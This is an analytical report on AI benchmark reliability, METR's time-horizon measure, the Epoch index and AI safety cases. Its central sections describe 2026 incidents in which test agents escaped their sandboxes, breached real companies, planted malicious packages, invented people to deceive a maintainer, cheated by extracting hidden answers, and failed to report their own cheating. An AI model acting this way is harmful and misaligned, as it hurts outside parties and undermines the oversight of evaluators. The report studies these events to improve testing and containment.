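The faults in SWE-bench Verified remained for 18 months before OpenAI's audit, and those in FrontierMath for 19 months before Epoch's correction, so publishing SWE-bench Verified's tasks didn't lead to much faster discovery. Earlier estimates of error rates were also far too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, but OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%. Careful reviewers seem to miss many faults until strong models repeatedly fail the same tasks. Models also make audits easier, since they can run the code and inspect every attempt.

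In these cases, the auditors had helped create the benchmark or had a stake in the results. OpenAI co-created SWE-bench Verified and competes on it. It also chose which tasks to audit based on the failures of its own model, o3. Removing only those tasks would have favoured o3 over models that fail on different ones. The faults are still real, and OpenAI's examples are easy to check, but a fair repair would also have to examine tasks that other companies' models fail and tasks that every model passes.

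No organisation is obliged to make such repairs. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified but didn't release a corrected version with its audit. Epoch labels the benchmark "Flawed" but continues to publish results on it. The SWE-bench website still offers it "for reliable evaluation". Developers have sometimes made their own repairs by leaving out tasks that don't run on their systems. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score from about 71.5% to 76% on all 500.

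Epoch handled FrontierMath better by keeping the old version available, giving the new one its own version number and publishing how many problems it had changed. The maintainer is the natural choice to check and correct a benchmark because no one else can issue an official correction. But maintainers can be short of money, as Inspect Evals' were, so it would be reasonable for the companies that advertise their scores to pay for regular audits, with the maintainer or an outside reviewer choosing which tasks to check.

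## METR's time horizon, a measurement on which others build forecasts

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro is hard to relate to anything outside the test. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors now study METR's chart of these horizons closely. Forecasters extend the chart into the future, so a mistake in it can affect many forecasts.

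### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one that involves writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones without processing any twice. According to METR's data, this takes a human 23 hours 37 minutes.

METR gets such times by paying professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it relies on other evidence, such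 as an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. METR finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives closely related tasks less weight so that a large family of them doesn't dominate the result.

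The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *q*:

*h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/*β*)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points give the slope, *β*. Since 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/*β*), *β* is about 0.58. For a 16-hour task (960 minutes), ln 289 − ln 960 is −1.20. Multiplying by 0.58 gives −0.70, which corresponds to an estimated chance of success of about one in three. This estimate is calculated from the two published points, and METR did not report it.

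A "five-hour" model can therefore fail many short tasks and complete some very long ones. The curve is also unreliable far from the 50% success point. For Opus 4.5, it implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that may be very easy or very hard for a model. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always completed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

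### How the measured trend has changed

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Although the models hadn't changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the measured trend since 2023 became steeper.

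| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year. The factor is about 7 if it doubles every 131 days and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days. Anyone who quotes METR's growth rate therefore has to choose a starting year, and that choice affects the rate more than the change of tasks does.

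METR moved from its own software to Inspect at the same time. With the new software, o3's horizon on identical tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the move, although two models scored significantly better in the old scaffold.

METR issued a correction on 3 March. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For strong models, which pass most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling choices.

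The note also shows how much the curve depends on tasks far shorter than the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores and refitted the curve, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which lengthened the estimated horizon.

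Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that makes up only five of the 228 tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at problems of this type. METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter how noisy the measurement is.

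### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and only five take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could report only a lower bound of 16 hours. It also put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

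With so few long tasks, a few disputed attempts can completely change the result. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, and human reviewers then decide how to score them.

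METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

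None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting every case of cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR called none of the numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

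METR has since added other kinds of measurement. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget, after which the human is. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, by METR's very uncertain estimate, and the six models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on five difficult tasks, including a version of the speedrun.

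*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

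*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR employee, doubts that METR can build enough similar but longer software tasks to measure the true horizons of coming models. By February 2026, agents had written an imperfect web browser and C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The employee therefore no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

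### Errors in the human times

Timing people on tasks that last days is expensive. The January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times, one fewer than before. In a March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

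Errors in METR's estimates of task length tend to lengthen the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated. When METR tried to correct for this, the 50% horizons of frontier models fell by around 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% was possible.

Another correction raises the horizon estimates instead. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up and might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and got horizons 28% to 47% higher, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

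The trend can be more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. If every task really takes *c* times as long as METR believes, every model's horizon is also *c* times as long, which shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

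A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Models' horizons passed through the range from two to 30 minutes between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so the chart may exaggerate how much models improved in that period.

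### How an error reaches other people's forecasts

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The horizon would have to double about 3.8 times, since log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8. That would take 11 months if it doubles every 89 days, 16 months if it doubles every 131 days, and two years if it doubles every 196 days.

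An error in the starting level matters less. If the true horizon were 20% shorter, the forecast date would move by about a third of a doubling time, or one to two months. ErnestScribbler puts the effect of a large systematic error in human times at a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by 1.2 doubling times, or three and a half to eight months. The biggest risks to a forecast are therefore mistakes that change the slope and the possibility that the trend won't continue.

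The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on this measurement. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project's description of METR's test as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". According to METR's February 2026 progress report, a METR researcher has also published a forecast of when AI will automate nearly all AI research, using a simplified version of the AI Futures model. Agreement between the two forecasts only weakly supports either, because the second takes its structure from the first.

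AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capabilities grow are more independent. They come from different tasks, so they would still hold if METR had mistimed its own. But they also measure difficulty in human working time, so any flaw in that approach would affect them too. The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities from many experts who answer separately. If many of those experts base their view of the trend on METR's chart, averaging their answers won't remove the chart's errors.

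METR also uses time horizons to judge risk. When it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, it cited a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough that moderate measurement errors would hardly have mattered. Such errors matter much more for a model whose horizon could be anywhere from 11 to 270 hours.

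### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. In simplified form, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula resembles METR's, but Epoch estimates *D* from the models' scores, while METR takes difficulty from human working time. An error in METR's timing therefore doesn't affect a benchmark's difficulty in the ECI, though faulty questions of the kind found in FrontierMath can.

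Some of this independence disappears when people convert one measure into the other. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Anyone using that rate would estimate a horizon four times as long for a model that scores ten points higher, even if the model had attempted none of METR's tasks. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index kept by Anthropic to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's errors carry over into such an estimate through the conversion rate, and the estimate applies that rate to models beyond the range where METR could check it.

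Evidence presented as separate can also overlap. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who lists METR's chart, the ECI and RE-Bench as separate evidence of exponential growth, but RE-Bench is part of METR's suite and had a large effect on Opus 4.6's result. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also republishes METR's figures, so finding the same number on both organisations' sites doesn't confirm it.

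Both measures have a deeper weakness because they rely mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Both measures could therefore rise quickly while models improved more slowly at everything else.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's index supported METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the increase to AI itself, but Naam cites two economists who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted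 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

OpenAI has proposed log-perplexity as a measure that requires neither tasks nor human completion times. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, as the average of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of a model's development, and differences in tokenizers and test text make companies' results hard to compare. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes to roughly six hours.

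### Software tests and ordinary work

Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will replace workers, and that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic graders, and agents do worse on messier tasks. A two-hour task is also one that would take a newcomer two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), complains that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

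METR responds to the objection that its tasks are nearly all software by arguing that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons differed in length between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The growth across fields supports the claim that AI is improving widely, but the differences in length mean that a horizon in hours measured on software can't be applied to a field such as law.

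Company data suggest a large gap between estimated time horizons and performance on real tasks, even within AI research. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons derived from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's use of people unfamiliar with a project might explain a factor of up to ten, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam made his own adjustments to OpenAI's numbers, for example for ambiguous tasks.

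Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty and to setting the bar at a 50% success rate. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR answers that 50% horizons are easier to measure accurately and that 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, so it expects similar growth at higher reliability.

OpenAI's figures cast doubt on this. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This rough calculation extends the curve to much shorter tasks than the figures cover. If it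 is approximately right, agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones, and a forecast of when companies can leave agents unsupervised shouldn't use the 50% trend.

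## Test environments that failed in 2026

Faulty questions and badly timed tasks lead to wrong numbers, but a faulty test environment can also harm people outside the test. In 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into real companies and tried to plant malicious code in real software.

### The incidents

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym in an environment without direct internet access. Its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models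 as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier signs of trouble involving the same package software. In May, agents used it to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

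OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs, each with a different Claude model. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two companies Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

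Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. One contractor, the Israeli start-up Irregular, had built the environments for all four. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Other developers had the same problem with Irregular's tests. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a model that exploited a real website because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google says the model stopped in each case after it identified the systems as real. Meta has also disclosed that its models got into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

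AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test AISI ran itself, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left. These percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent working alone would misbehave.

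### One fault, several developers

The Irregular cases are an example of what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems that people expected to fail independently. Four competing developers relied on one contractor, and all four were exposed when its environments had an open internet connection. The earliest known incident happened in January, but Anthropic and Irregular didn't know about the open connection until late July.

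Suppose each developer's test environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If four developers use separately built environments, the chance that all four are faulty is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If they all use the same environment, the chance is 5%. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 in both cases, so sharing doesn't make any one developer less safe. But sharing makes it much more likely that every developer is affected at once and nobody has a sound environment to compare with. The benefit of sharing is that a single discovery can lead to a repair for everyone.

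The Record reports that Irregular argues the disclosures "refer to the same underlying issue" and stem from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Anthropic's account supports him, since its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. Irregular may still have reused one scenario across developers, because tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models all included a fictional target with a real company's name. The shared name would have done no harm if the internet connection had been closed.

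The Hugging Face and AISI incidents did not involve this supplier or this fault. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools.

AISI and Anthropic had made similar assumptions. Anthropic's four prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training. Neither organisation had monitoring that stopped these runs as they went wrong. Some tasks were also impossible as set. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed, although other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

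AISI says its choice of settings was common practice. A second contractor following the same practice would have given developers less protection than the calculation above suggests, because shared habits can cause common-mode failures, as shared software can.

### How cheating distorts the score

An agent that attacks the wrong company isn't attempting the task its evaluators set, so the run provides little evidence of whether it can do that task. Milder forms of this problem are widespread. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

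All five models in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. CyberScoop lists them as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often.

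How much cheating raises a model's score depends on which tasks it cheats on. Suppose a model can honestly solve 40% of tasks, cheats in 14% of runs, and passes undetected in half of those. If it cheats at random, it scores 0.86 × 40% + 0.14 × 50%, or about 41%. If it cheats only on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, it scores 40% + 7%, or 47%. The second case is probably more realistic, since AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules. Evaluators who catch the cheating still have to decide how to score it, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

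Models don't reliably report their own cheating. When AISI asked, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, though its readers could have missed some cases.

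Why the agents cheated affects which repair would work. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. METR, which reviewed the agents' behaviour and reasoning, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked. New questions would make stolen answers useless. But an agent that learns what a scorer accepts might be able to pass on new questions too, and on every other test that uses the same scorer.

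### Evaluation awareness and propensity tests

Test environments often contain clues that help a model recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). In April 2026, AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The coding audits by Kissane and colleagues showed that using real deployment materials doesn't remove all such clues.

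When Anthropic tested models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions, they had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

To see how this affects a propensity test, let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model thinks it is in a test. Let *T* be its rate of harmful behaviour when it thinks so, and *R* its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The test measures

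*aT* + (1 − *a*)*R*.

For ordinary use, the rate of harmful behaviour when the model thinks its actions are real (*R*) usually matters most. Suppose the model thinks it is in a test in 90% of runs (*a* = 90%) and never behaves harmfully in those runs (*T* = 0), but *R* is 5%. The test then shows harmful behaviour in 0.5% of runs, a tenth of *R*. If *T* and *R* are equal, awareness makes no difference. The test score alone can't distinguish these cases, so a good result from a model that knows it is in a test is weak evidence of safety. But the awareness isn't evidence that the model is hiding anything.

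People usually worry that *T* is lower than *R*, because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. The 2026 incidents suggest that *T* can also be higher, because a model may attack freely when it thinks nobody can get hurt. A test would then overstate the danger in situations the model recognises as real. But the model may also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it published the malicious package.

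It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to consider it real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that Anthropic's own earlier claims about the model's beliefs were too strong.

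A model that stops can also look safer than it is. In its July report, Anthropic took some encouragement from the research model's decision to stop, but when Anthropic reran the model, it usually continued the attack. Google has similarly argued that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment because the model stopped in all three cases. Three cases are too few to show this, because a model that stopped only 37% of the time would still stop in all three about one time in 20.

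### What the testers changed

AISI ended all runs of the evaluation within an hour of its security alert on 28 July. It promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also decided that evaluators must now justify internet access rather than having it by default. AISI published an update on its security changes and remaining work on 1 October, and a follow-up on Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October.

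Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it concedes that it had largely relied on a "single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It has since resumed testing and asked outside evaluators who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to close the internet connection by default and check it before every evaluation. It also asked them to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs live.

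Anthropic also asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open, but the statement would then be false and would give the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is simulated.

Transcript review has improved but remains fallible. After its first search missed the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity. Anthropic also tested new monitors on the old transcripts. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated.

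Outsiders are also reviewing the incidents. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI says it plans to review its own incident with METR. OpenAI said it would review how it works with third-party testers.

Disclosure has been less consistent. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Irregular told the developers in late July, but they went public separately, with Google last, about seven weeks later. Google had not thought the incidents warranted disclosure because they caused the companies no harm. This test seems too narrow, because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to begin its review two days later, which uncovered the open connection at a contractor its competitors also used. Google's delay probably didn't prolong the fault, since Irregular already knew about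 it, but the delay did keep evidence about Gemini's behaviour from outsiders.

### Realistic tests and contained tests

Evaluators have good reason to give agents internet access, because real attackers have it. Without it, an agent may fail only because it lacks a tool, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the model can't carry out an attack. Installing tools in advance helps, but evaluators then have to guess which ones the agent would choose.

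Realistic details create a similar conflict. Cyber tests often imitate real companies, so an agent that reaches the internet may not notice that it has left the exercise. Making the test obviously fictional would reduce that risk but increase evaluation awareness. Stating limits explicitly also has a drawback, because the test can no longer show whether an agent would respect a limit that nobody mentioned.

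It therefore makes sense to run capability and propensity tests separately. Capability tests can use strict network controls and explicit limits, because an agent that refuses to leave the test network can still hack just as well inside it. Propensity tests can give agents a chance to misbehave in a complete simulation. AISI did this in September and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported a rate of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test put no outsiders at risk, but either model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, so the percentages don't show how often it would attack real software.

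## A reusable safety case for a model that lacks a dangerous capability

Developers have to decide from test results whether to release a model, even though tests can fail in many ways. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision so that others can check it. In 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a template for the simplest kind, an inability argument, in which a developer argues that its model is too weak to do serious harm. Developers can reuse much of the template, but only while this is true of their models.

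### Safety cases before AI

After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, the offshore oil industry adopted safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry already used. Regulations from 1992 require operators to argue that their own installation is safe. Safety cases also became normal in military aviation. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard graphical notation, according to Feakins and colleagues.

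The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but in September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, found that the safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up a few years earlier, should have caught the design flaws behind the fire. The people responsible for it had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, so they treated the work as a paper exercise.

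An AI developer that wants to sell its model has a similar reason to look for evidence that the model is safe and to overlook evidence that it isn't. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends appointing challengers inside and outside the company to find flaws. It gives the example of a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One of the reviewers said they found it partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

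### Claims, arguments and evidence

Goemans and colleagues wrote the template in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something that supports it directly, such as a test result. An argument is an explanation of why lower claims or evidence justify the claim above them. The main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation, has six kinds of building block. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because it is easier for newcomers to read.

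The template mostly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, while substitution replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to test. Each depends on a side-claim, such as "these parts cover everything" or "these tasks resemble real attacks".

A defeater can weaken a claim in three ways. Suppose a model fails a test, and its developer therefore claims that it can't find software vulnerabilities. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a user's report of a vulnerability the model found. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that the grader rejected correct answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the test result, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim, perhaps because the tasks were puzzles unlike real software.

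### The cyberattack template, level by level

The top-level claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would include similar claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. It would also need a side-claim that these cover all the major risks and that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together. A defeater is that small risks add up. Five independent dangers that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster have an almost 5% chance of causing at least one. An outside assessment of the combined risk would help to answer this.

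The next level divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer has to show that, after release, it would notice a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. One defeater is that the harm could come too quickly for the developer to respond, and timed shutdown drills would help to answer it. Another is that the developer would lose money by taking the model offline, so Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of that decision. Neither answer works for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it.

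For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. This attacker might be a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The AI gives "uplift" if it lets the analyst perform at a higher tier, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

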